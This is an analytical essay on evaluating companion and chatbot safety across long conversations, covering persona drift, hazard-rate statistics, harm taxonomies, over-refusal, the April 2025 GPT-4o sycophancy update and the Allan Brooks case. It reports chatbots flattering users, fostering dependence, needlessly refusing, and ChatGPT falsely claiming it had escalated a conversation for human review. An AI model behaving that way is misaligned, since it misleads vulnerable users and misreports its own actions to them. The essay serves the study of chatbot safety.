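Developers train a model to play the character of a helpful assistant, but the same model has also learned to write as thousands of other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whether three open models stay in character. They had each model play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its internal activity. They then took the model's activity as the ordinary assistant and subtracted its average activity across the other roles. The result is a direction, and the model's position along it indicates how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

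In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed close to their assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This happened in all three models tested, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

A chatbot's behaviour may change mainly because the user's messages change, rather than because the conversation gets longer. The user's latest message alone explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. If a chatbot has drifted because the user moved on to painful subjects, a question about a spreadsheet would probably reverse the drift. The effects of length and of the latest message are hard to separate, because what the user writes depends on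 the conversation so far.

Models that had drifted far from the assistant character were more likely to respond harmfully, although the correlation was moderate and some of the other characters were harmless. In one case study, Qwen 3 32B told a user who was withdrawing from other people, "I will be with you forever". When the researchers replayed the same user messages while holding the model's activity within its normal range, the model suggested contact with others. This is good evidence that the drift contributed to the harmful responses, at least in the few conversations they examined. None of the three models was among the most capable of its time.

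A chatbot's persona can also drift in coding sessions if they last long enough. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports this drift across 23 models from ten organisations. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. However, the models were continuing sessions recorded with other models, so the result doesn't show how far each would drift in its own sessions.

### Old text falls out of the context window

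Text that has left the context window cannot influence the reply. How soon text leaves the window depends on the product. If each turn takes up 400 tokens, a window of 8,000 tokens holds 20 turns and a window of a million holds 2,500.

A summary of the older text can omit a crucial detail, such as a mention of pills in the bathroom. It may also preserve traits the developer wants to remove. In the *ContextEcho* tests, condensing the history did not reliably reset a model's persona. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens to remind the model of its role worked much better.

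Text can also lose influence while it is still in the context window. Laban and Hayashi found that models gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to those in between.

### What tests of longer conversations have found

In October 2025, two months after its warning about long conversations, OpenAI reported progress. It estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in a set of hard, long conversations, which were based on real-world scenarios and selected because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI cautions that error rates on such material do not represent average traffic.

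The figure is hard to interpret because the announcement does not specify whether 95% of conversations or 95% of replies are free of failures. If it means conversations, one in 20 would contain a failure. If it means replies, and failures are independent, only about 36% of 20-turn conversations would be free of failures (0.95^20). OpenAI announced further changes in May 2026, so the result describes an older system.

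*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), published that October, describes a much more detailed test. It covers 13 categories of harm, including self-harm, verbal abuse, manipulation and control, with 100 simulated users for each. Each of the 1,300 settings combines a user, a matching companion character and a scenario that could lead the chatbot to behave badly in one specific way.

Gemini 3.8 Flash played the users and was instructed to push the companion towards the behaviour being tested. Ten models played the companion and were not told what was being tested. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged each dialogue unsafe if the companion clearly showed the behaviour. On a sample of 390 dialogues, its judgements matched those of human reviewers almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.95).

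The team ran every setting at four lengths, generating new dialogues for each length. On average, 9.80% of dialogues were unsafe at one turn, 19.71% at three, 25.08% at five and 28.14% at seven. These are rates under deliberate pressure, and they depend on which model plays the user. In a smaller comparison, 18.65% of dialogues were unsafe with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the user and 5.13% with GPT-4o mini.

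The models differed widely. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose from 1.24% at one turn to 5.39% at seven, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 23.02% to 57.91%. The rate dipped slightly between five and seven turns for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. A one-turn test would also have missed some of the differences. MiniMax-M3 and MiMo V2.6 Pro looked about equally safe at one turn, with rates of 2.63% and 2.72%, but at seven turns their rates were 18.45% and 9.86%.

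A model with a low average failure rate could still fail often in one category. GPT-5.6 Luna had the best overall record but failed in 27% of dialogues about infidelity, a category that includes a romantic companion declaring love for someone else.

Of the seven-turn dialogues that became unsafe, only 16.42% did so at turn 1. After turn 3, 43.56% were still safe, and 15.92% first failed at turn 6 or 7.

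### Do safeguards decay, or are there just more chances to fail?

Even if its safeguards don't weaken, a chatbot is more likely to fail at least once in a longer conversation, because each additional reply is another chance to fail. Similarly, someone who rolls a die seven times is more likely to see a six than someone who rolls it once, although the odds are the same on each roll. *CompanionSafe* therefore doesn't establish that safeguards weaken over time.

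Some illustrative arithmetic shows how strong this effect is. If the chance of failure were 9.8% at every turn, independently of what had happened before, the share of dialogues with at least one failure by turn seven would be

1 − (1 − 0.098)^7 ≈ 51%

The observed 28% is far lower. The total can therefore rise whether safeguards weaken, stay the same or improve as the conversation goes on.

To separate these possibilities, testers need the failure rate per turn among conversations that are still clean:

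h(t) = conversations that first fail at turn t / conversations still clean before turn t

The chance that a chatbot first fails at turn t, given that it hasn't failed earlier, is called the hazard, h(t). Statisticians also use hazards to study things like survival after an operation. If all conversations are alike, h(t) rises with t when the chatbot's behaviour gets worse as the conversation goes on, while a flat h(t) means that longer conversations fail more often only because they have more turns in which to fail.

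The rates in the table are rough estimates based on figures published in *CompanionSafe*. They combine the seven-turn unsafe rate with the shares of failures that began at each stage. They are illustrative, and the study does not report them.

| Turns | Dialogues still clean beforehand, per 100 | First failures, per 100 | Failure rate per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.6 | 4.6% |
| 2–3 | 95.4 | 11.3 | 6.1% |
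| 4–5 | 84.1 | 7.8 | 4.7% |
| 6–7 | 76.3 | 4.5 | 3.0% |

The rate rises a little after the first turn and then falls, so behaviour doesn't appear to worsen steadily. It is also unclear why only 4.6% of the seven-turn dialogues failed at turn 1, when 9.8% of the one-turn dialogues did. The simulated user may have pressed harder when it had only one message, or the judge may have overlooked mild early breaches when worse ones followed.

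A falling failure rate doesn't prove that safeguards hold up, either, because the conversations most likely to fail tend to fail early and drop out of the count. Suppose 30% of conversations have a 20% chance of failing at each turn, and the other 70% never fail. The overall rate falls from 6% at turn 1 to 2% by turn 7, though no conversation has become safer. The table pools ten very different models, so this effect certainly accounts for some of the fall. It could hide real decay in one model or one kind of conversation, so testers would have to calculate the rate for each separately.

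Some researchers already measure conversations this way. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) followed nine models that had answered a question correctly and then received up to eight messages urging them to reconsider. The risk of giving in was not constant and seemed to accelerate. However, this study tested persistent pressure on a single factual answer, and a conversation about loneliness may work differently. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) plots the share of dialogues still safe after each of ten turns, which is the same information in another form.

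An experiment could avoid the problem of weak cases dropping out. Testers would write one message, such as a hint at suicidal thoughts, and insert it after 2, 20 or 200 turns of otherwise similar conversation, choosing the length at random. If the replies were worse after 200 turns, the longer history would be the cause.

The answer matters most for conversations longer than anyone has tested. If the dialogues in *CompanionSafe* continued to fail at 3% per turn, about 81% would have failed by turn 50. If the rate dropped to zero after turn 7, the total would stay at 28%. Seven turns of data cannot rule out either outcome, and real conversations can run far longer than that, or than the 20 turns that Kirgis and colleagues ran. The conversations studied in *The Dynamics of Delusion* averaged more than 20,000 messages per person.

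## What counts as bad behaviour in an open-ended conversation?

A failure rate depends on how failure is defined. Liao and colleagues found that 28% of seven-turn dialogues were unsafe, based on 13 written definitions. Other definitions would have produced a different figure from the same dialogues.

A chatbot can harm people through the content of a reply, the way it relates to them, or the course a conversation takes. Harmful content, such as instructions for a method of suicide, is usually recognisable from a single reply. A chatbot can also treat the user badly, for instance by manipulating them, controlling them or encouraging dependence. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who asked the companion app Replika whether to leave work early. The chatbot said yes, "because you want to spend more time with me". A reviewer needs to know something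 about the relationship to see what is wrong with that reply. Finally, a conversation as a whole can lead somewhere bad even though no single reply breaks a rule, as in the invented exchange about the quarrel with the sister.

It is hard to write a rule against a conversation that becomes harmful gradually, because an affectionate reply can be fine once and worrying the twentieth time. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore track how eight behaviours that could plausibly contribute to psychological harm build up, instead of trying to label replies as harmful. Four of the behaviours are claims by the chatbot to have consciousness, a human life history, a body or emotions. The other four are asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presenting itself as better than human company, promising to agree whatever happens, and helping the user violate someone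 else's privacy.

The Microsoft team ran its detectors on 705 conversations from a study of people whose chats showed signs of delusion. If a behaviour appeared in one reply, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear in the next, depending on the behaviour. Part of this clustering may reflect a few intense conversations in which all the behaviours were more common. Akpinar and colleagues stress that a detection is not evidence that anyone was harmed, and that researchers still need to find out which patterns predict harm.

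The method would probably flag nothing in the conversation about the sister. The chatbot said it was glad the user felt heard, but the definition of claiming emotions excludes conventional pleasantries. It invited her to come back at any hour, but didn't say it would miss her. A detector can recognise each of the eight behaviours in a single reply, but a conversation can go badly without any of them.

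### From a value to a label

Reviewers can't count a companion chatbot's inconsiderate replies until they agree on what one looks like. A taxonomy is meant to settle this by listing kinds of bad behaviour, with rules for recognising each. Zhang and colleagues built one from 35,390 conversation excerpts and posts by 10,149 Replika users on Reddit. They began with categories from existing lists of AI harms, such as emotional harm and financial loss. Two researchers tested these on 400 excerpts and found that they focused on consequences and left out manipulation, sexual harassment and infidelity. The team then rewrote the list around what the chatbot does, drawing on research into human relationships, and ended up with 13 categories in six groups.

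| Group | Categories, with share of harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | Sexual misconduct 16.3%, antisocial behaviour 10%, physical aggression 8% |
| Relational transgression | Disregard 13.2%, control 6.2%, manipulation 3.5%, infidelity 3% |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | Verbal abuse 6.4%, biased opinion 3% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | Substance abuse 4.5%, self-harm and suicide 2.9% |
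| Privacy violations | 4.1% |

These shares are of about 10,300 harmful instances found in conversations that users chose to post, so they don't measure how often Replika behaved this way in general.

A category like disregard is still broad, covering behaviour that is inconsiderate or dismissive of the user's feelings, needs or "the significance of their relationship". Liao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 break the 13 categories down into 135 specific test points, which they reviewed by hand. Disregard has 16 test points, one of which is dismissing the user's stated feelings as trivial. A reviewer can judge whether a chatbot did that much more easily than whether it was considerate. But a chatbot may also be inconsiderate in ways that the 16 test points don't cover.

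Two taxonomies can use similar names for different things. For Liao and colleagues, a privacy violation is the chatbot prying into or misusing the user's own information, while the privacy category in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* covers helping the user monitor or expose another person, so a chatbot could do well on one and badly on the other.

OpenAI uses taxonomies that also describe the user's condition. Its taxonomy for emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from signs that someone is becoming attached to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The one for mental health covers psychosis and mania as well as less severe signs, such as an isolated delusion. Both describe ideal and undesired replies. In OpenAI's example of a good reply to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, the chatbot takes the fear seriously,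 says plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests people to talk to. Reviewers who use these taxonomies have to judge both the person's state and the reply, and can be wrong about either.

### One reply, two verdicts

Another of OpenAI's examples shows how two taxonomies can conflict. A user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The chatbot thanks them and answers, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them." It adds that the user deserves connection with others too, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

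This is a good reply under OpenAI's emotional reliance taxonomy, because preferring AIs to people may be a sign of exclusive attachment and the chatbot responds by encouraging real-world connection.

Suppose a Replika user sends the same message to a companion that has played their romantic partner for two years, and receives the same reply. The user has said something affectionate, and the companion has answered by describing itself as a supplement to other people. A reviewer using the taxonomy by Zhang and colleagues would have to consider whether the reply counts as disregard. They could reasonably decide that it dismisses the significance of the relationship. Another reviewer might accept it because the tone is warm.

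*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) uses a third taxonomy, in which an AI grader chooses one of eight kinds of harm or "No Harm". Disregard is not one of the eight, so the question would not arise. Five of the 13 categories in the table, which account for 42% of the harmful instances, have no direct counterpart in this list. A company could therefore improve its results by switching taxonomies, even if its chatbot's behaviour stayed the same.

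These verdicts differ because people disagree about what a companion chatbot is for. Those who see it as a partner expect it to honour the relationship, while those who see it as a supplement to human company expect it to sometimes play the relationship down. The conflict is sharpest over infidelity, where GPT-5.6 Luna did poorly in *CompanionSafe*. A chatbot can pass that test by staying a devoted, exclusive partner. But declaring its love without making clear that this is role-play counts as claiming emotions, one of the eight behaviours on the Microsoft list.

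### How context changes the verdict

The same reply can be acceptable in one conversation and a failure in another. Erotic role-play with Replika was originally a paid feature for adults. The same messages sent to a 14-year-old count as sexual misconduct under Zhang and colleagues' definition, even if the child asked for them. The transcript may not reveal the user's age. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, has additional rules for users under 18. But OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation".

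Role-play makes it unclear whether a statement is meant literally. The chatbot Replika often narrates actions, such as a hug, between asterisks. When Akpinar and colleagues ran an AI grader on 7,637 of Replika's replies, it marked 26.7% as claiming to have a physical body. Of the marked replies, 77% contained actions between asterisks, compared with 25% of the others. Replika often misled its users if a narrated hug counts as a false claim about having a body, but many of the grader's marks are mistakes if both sides understand the hug as part of a game. The researchers concluded that they would need more human review to find out.

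Exceptions for fiction can be inconsistent even within one taxonomy. Liao and colleagues exempt speech that is clearly role-play from their category of false information, so a character may say that it lives in Paris. But a character that gets drunk and enjoys it violates one of the test points for substance abuse, so a novelist who uses the chatbot to draft a bar scene could easily cause it to fail.

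Whether a reply is bad can also depend on what the user disclosed earlier. A request for a 500-calorie daily meal plan may come from a patient whose doctor is supervising the diet, or from someone with an eating disorder. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* describes tests by Mpathic, a company that AI developers pay to help improve their models and that therefore has a commercial interest in finding problems. Fifty clinicians designed 300 role-played conversations about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and a separate benchmark covered eating disorders. The six models tested mostly handled explicit suicide risk well. They did worse with eating disorders, where they missed subtler signs, and the benchmark included indirect cues that users presented as fitness or discipline. A reviewer who read only the last message could miss the same cues.

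There is less evidence about culture. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not represent different cultural contexts, and Zhang and colleagues drew on a single Reddit community. Suppose a 25-year-old asks whether to move out against their parents' wishes, and the chatbot replies that nobody else has a say. Some users would feel that this respects their independence, while others would feel that it dismisses an obligation they take seriously, which could count as disregard.

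### Refusing too much

A chatbot can also fail people by being too cautious. *CompanionSafe*, the study by Liao and colleagues, counts a dialogue as safe if the chatbot declines, redirects or otherwise avoids the harmful behaviour. A chatbot that refused every request would therefore pass in most of the 13 categories, though it might fail in the disregard category.

OpenAI counts some kinds of caution as violations. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The chatbot should provide the plan, and it violates OpenAI's standard if it first insists on an ethical justification.

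Suppose 1,000 adults ask for help with a bleak story about suicide, and ten of them are really describing their own plans. A chatbot that refuses everyone turns away 990 writers, and a bare refusal may not help the other ten either. One that helps everyone serves the writers well but may put the ten in danger. The first chatbot looks perfect if the test contains only conversations like the ten, and the second looks perfect if it contains only conversations like the other 990. Testers need both kinds of case, and should report harmful replies and needless refusals separately, because a combined score doesn't show which mistake the chatbot makes.

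Erotic role-play was among the Replika app's most popular features. But users who regarded Replika as just a friend, and some underage users, reported sexual advances that continued after they objected. The company abruptly shut the feature down in early 2023 and restored it for selected users a month later.

Those who think adults should be free to choose such conversations can argue that the failure was ignoring users' refusals and reaching children. The solution would then be better age checks and a chatbot that stops when told to. Adults read violent novels and erotica without asking anyone's permission. A person with dark thoughts may also have nobody else who will listen, and a chatbot's refusal can confirm their feeling that the subject is unspeakable. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* defends a similar principle of intellectual freedom, under which people should be able to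 explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". Akpinar and colleagues add the practical concern that outright suppression can drive users to less restrictive platforms.

This case is strong for a single request from a well-informed adult, but weaker for a relationship that lasts many months, because the product can influence what the user wants. Zhang and colleagues found that Replika encouraged people to buy virtual outfits and upgrade their subscriptions, and sometimes expressed jealousy when they talked about human relationships. Someone who freely chose an intimate chatbot companion in January may have fewer friends to turn to by June, partly because of that choice. A rule based on what the user wants at each moment could permit every step toward that outcome.

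### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' approval can be misleading, as OpenAI learned when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions.

The problem came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

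Before release, OpenAI tested the model offline on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested replies about subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy.

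OpenAI relied on encouraging numbers despite the unease of a few experts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear from usage data and feedback. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before launches, let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing.

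### Why approval is not enough

The A/B test was a poor check partly because it measured something close to what the training had rewarded. OpenAI trained the model on users' ratings, then judged it by ratings, preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to win users' approval would naturally do well.

Users also judge a reply before they see its consequences. Someone who gets help with a furious email to their boss may give the reply a thumbs-up, then wake up the next morning and regret sending the email. In other cases, the user's judgement is itself unreliable. A person who believes that their neighbours are spying on them will probably prefer a chatbot that agrees.

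Average ratings can hide harm to a few users. If 98 users in 100 find a new version of a chatbot slightly more pleasant, but it makes the other two angrier and more isolated, its average rating will probably rise, and even those two may rate it highly.

Ratings are still useful evidence. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback was among the signals that led it to withdraw the update. A company that ignored what users wanted would also risk being paternalistic, which defenders of adult choice object to. But a standard based on approval also needs another criterion to determine when a reply that pleased the user was still bad.

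### Published standards keep changing

OpenAI's published standard already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. The standard did not protect users, because no launch test measured whether the model was sycophantic.

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and has changed its emphasis several times. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) made as many instructions as possible "guidelines" that context can override, partly to avoid being paternalistic. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly agreed to some swearing. By October 2025, OpenAI had added more explicit protections for vulnerable users. Under these, the model should support users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk.

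In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI explained that it writes detailed rules because "be honest" is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". It wants the rules to be specific enough that one reader can write a reply to a realistic prompt and another can recognise it as clearly acceptable or unacceptable. The company also released test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible.

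OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, puts more weight on judgement in situations that instructions don't explicitly address. The revised Spec rests on five values: the model should serve what people really intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and take care over those it affects. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance and added a section on how past conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Users can still ask for a one-sided answer, but the model should not give one merely because a user seems likely to welcome it.

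The Spec changed less than its new structure suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the order of authority among instructions was fundamentally unchanged and that the red lines had not changed at all. The Spec still consists mainly of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September. A reviewer comparing chatbots from different companies therefore has to decide whether to judge each by its maker's standard or all of them by a common one.

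It is harder to check whether a chatbot used good judgement than whether it followed a rule. If a rule requires the chatbot to give a helpline number whenever someone mentions suicide, a reviewer can check compliance in seconds. But a chatbot that follows the rule will also interrupt a grieving widow and a student writing an essay on *Hamlet* to give them the number. A chatbot allowed to use judgement could handle both conversations better, but reviewers would then have to decide for themselves whether it judged well.

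The revised Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, discusses the tension between pleasing users and overruling them. The model should consider how the user might feel after more thought, for instance about sending an angry email, and can raise this with them, but it should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. In the conversation about the sister, the chatbot could follow this advice by asking the user how she is before it writes the message saying that she will be out of touch. A reviewer can check from the transcript whether it asked, but not what she would have wanted on reflection. One reviewer may fault the chatbot for a lack of care if it writes the message immediately, while another may fault it for paternalism if it asks three times.

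Well-chosen examples can narrow such disagreements by showing where acceptable behaviour ends. But Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples because several considerations all point to the same answer, so the examples give little guidance on hard cases.

Changing the standard also makes results from different dates harder to compare. OpenAI reports that its newer models comply better with the Spec and believes the improvement is mostly real. But it acknowledges a small effect from grading older models against more recent policies, some of which did not exist when it trained those models. Testers comparing two models can avoid this problem by keeping the transcripts and grading both sets against the same dated version of the standard.

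## How much can human reviewers read, and how far do they agree?

Once testers have a written standard, someone has to read the conversations and apply it. People read ordinary prose at about 250 words a minute. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, who runs a small business in Canada, was in the middle of a conversation with ChatGPT that ran to more than a million words, longer than all seven Harry Potter books together. Reading it once takes

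1,000,000 / 250 = 4,000 minutes ≈ 67 hours

That is more than eight working days, with no time for taking notes, checking earlier passages or reaching a verdict.

Most conversations are much shorter, but there are many of them. Suppose the average one has 1,000 words and takes four minutes to read. Under the rule of three, testers need about 300,000 conversations without a failure to show that a chatbot fails less than once in 100,000. Reading them would take one person 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, and twice that if a second person checked every verdict. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one such conversation a week, reading them all would take two million full-time reviewers.

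Even if software picks out the worrying conversations, a lot of reading remains. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 1.8 million people a week. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each person's conversations, OpenAI would need 7,500 of them working 40 hours a week. It would need more to read the false alarms that any such filter produces.

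### The Allan Brooks case

Over about three weeks and 300 hours, ChatGPT convinced Brooks, a 47-year-old with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency about holes in internet security. According to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), he broke free of these beliefs with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

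Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. Adler (2025) writes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that when Brooks told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, it replied that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally right now". A few hours later, it told Brooks that the session had produced several critical flags and was awaiting human review as a serious incident.

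None of this was true. ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, yet he found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added the ability since he left, which it had not. Such a promise can also do harm, because a user who believes staff already have the report has less reason to contact them.

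Brooks did contact OpenAI. After some automated messages, its support team explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it stored about him. He answered that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked them to pass it to the safety or legal team. OpenAI replied that chatbots can make things up and suggested giving bad answers a thumbs-down. He wrote again and attached files of excerpts, but still nobody engaged with the details. Adler has some sympathy for the company, since many support staff aren't equipped to help people in crisis and the volume of messages is enormous. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards.

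Other complaints have fared no better. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT replies, including some to a supposed 13-year-old. According to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the one answer it received did not address the harmful content. Twenty reports are too few to show how OpenAI handles complaints in general, but they suggest that Brooks's experience was not an isolated case.

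Software could have flagged the conversation earlier. Adler ran the transcript through classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that OpenAI had developed with MIT researchers and released publicly. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique. How useful they would be as an alarm depends on how often they also mark harmless conversations.

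A reviewer would not need 67 hours to find behaviour this common. Ten messages picked at random from the transcript would include, on average, eight or nine that the classifiers marked as unwavering agreement. The same sample would probably miss anything that appeared in only a few messages, such as a particular piece of dangerous advice.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, however, that OpenAI's investigators at the time searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. More reviewers with the same instructions would therefore have made little difference to Brooks.

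### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest way to compare two reviewers' verdicts on the same material is to calculate the percentage that match. This figure can be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10% of replies at random, without reading them. They both flag a reply 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they agree on 82% of replies.

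Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the two reviewers agree on 90% of replies, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. This is a little less than half of the possible improvement over chance.

The counts for 1,000 replies show why 90% sounds better than it is.

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes |
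|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 50 | 50 |
| First reviewer passes | 50 | 850 |

Nearly all of the agreement comes from the 850 replies that neither reviewer flagged. At least one reviewer flagged the other 150, but both flagged only 50 of those. If the company acted on the first reviewer's flags alone, half of the replies it acted on would be ones the second reviewer did not flag.

One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common failures are in the sample. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of bad replies and wrongly flag 5% of good ones, making their mistakes independently. On a difficult test where half the replies are bad, they agree 86% of the time and their kappa is 0.72. In a sample where 2% of the replies are bad, they agree 90% of the time, but their kappa falls to 0.23 because most of their flags are now false alarms, and they seldom raise the same one.

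A good kappa on a set of hard cases doesn't mean reviewers will agree as well on ordinary conversations. Anyone who publishes a kappa should also publish the table it was calculated from, or at least the share of replies each reviewer flagged.

### How far clinicians agree

For its October 2025 update, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 model responses in serious mental health situations. Two experts judging the same response agreed on whether it was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability.

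Kappa can't be calculated from these percentages without knowing how many responses the clinicians marked as undesirable. The table shows what kappa would be for three assumed shares, if both clinicians marked the same share.

| Share marked undesirable | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa if they agree 71% of the time | Kappa if they agree 77% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
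| 30% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

So the same agreement could be moderate or barely better than guessing. OpenAI's announcement gives the experts' results only as relative changes. The experts found 39% fewer undesired responses than with GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance.

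The improvement is more believable than the agreement figures might suggest. Suppose the true share of bad responses fell from 40% to 20%, and reviewers missed a fifth of the bad ones and wrongly flagged a tenth of the good ones. They would have recorded a fall from 38% to 24%, which is a relative reduction of 37% instead of the true 50%, so their mistakes would make the improvement look smaller. This assumes that reviewers make mistakes at the same rates with both models. If the newer model writes in a warmer or more polished style that makes reviewers more forgiving, their errors could make the improvement look larger than it is.

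OpenAI's agreement figures are for individual responses, and a whole conversation gives reviewers more to disagree about. In the invented conversation about the quarrel with the sister, one reviewer might object to the fourth reply, where the chatbot invites the woman to come back at any hour, and another to the fifth, where it writes her farewell message. They would agree that the conversation as a whole failed, but if they judged each reply separately, they would disagree about two of them. With a long transcript, reviewers may also disagree because they remember different parts.

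Written definitions help reviewers agree but do not remove all disagreement. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the two research assistants reached moderate agreement.

### Mistakes and differences of judgement

Two reviewers can disagree because one of them made a mistake. A tired reader may overlook a mention of pills at turn 14 or click the wrong box. Reviewers can also disagree after reading every word, because they have different views about what helps. Suppose a user writes that they often think about dying but have no plans. One clinician may want the chatbot to give a crisis line at once. Another may think that this would feel like a dismissal, and that the chatbot should first ask what has been happening.

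Careless mistakes and sincere differences of opinion call for different remedies. If reviewers make careless mistakes in 10% of cases, independently of one another, the majority verdict of three reviewers is wrong in only 2.8% of cases. But if a third of clinicians sincerely hold a minority view of some reply, a panel of three picked at random will reach the minority's verdict about 26% of the time. A panel of a hundred would almost always reach the majority's verdict, but that shows only which view is more common.

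Testers can help separate oversights from real disagreement by giving reviewers some of the same transcripts again a few weeks later. A reviewer who contradicts their own earlier verdict has probably been careless, or found the case very close. Testers can also ask two reviewers who disagree to point to the passage that decided their verdict. If one of them says they didn't see the other's passage, it was an oversight. If both had seen it and neither changes their mind, the disagreement is real, and the testers should report it as a finding about the case, because averaging the verdicts would suggest more certainty than the profession has.

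OpenAI says it uses disagreement among its experts to learn where professional opinions differ. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged that experts remain unsure how a chatbot should best handle conversations about suicide. In some cases, there may therefore be no correct verdict for a reviewer to reach.

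Agreement does not prove that reviewers are right, either, because two people trained with the same instructions may overlook the same problem.

Despite these limits, people can notice a problem before anyone has defined a category for it. Before OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried the new version and found it too eager to validate the user. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, which may still be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test.

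### Who reads ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI employs people to read real conversations. Some rate replies so that the company can improve its models, and others look at conversations that may involve danger.

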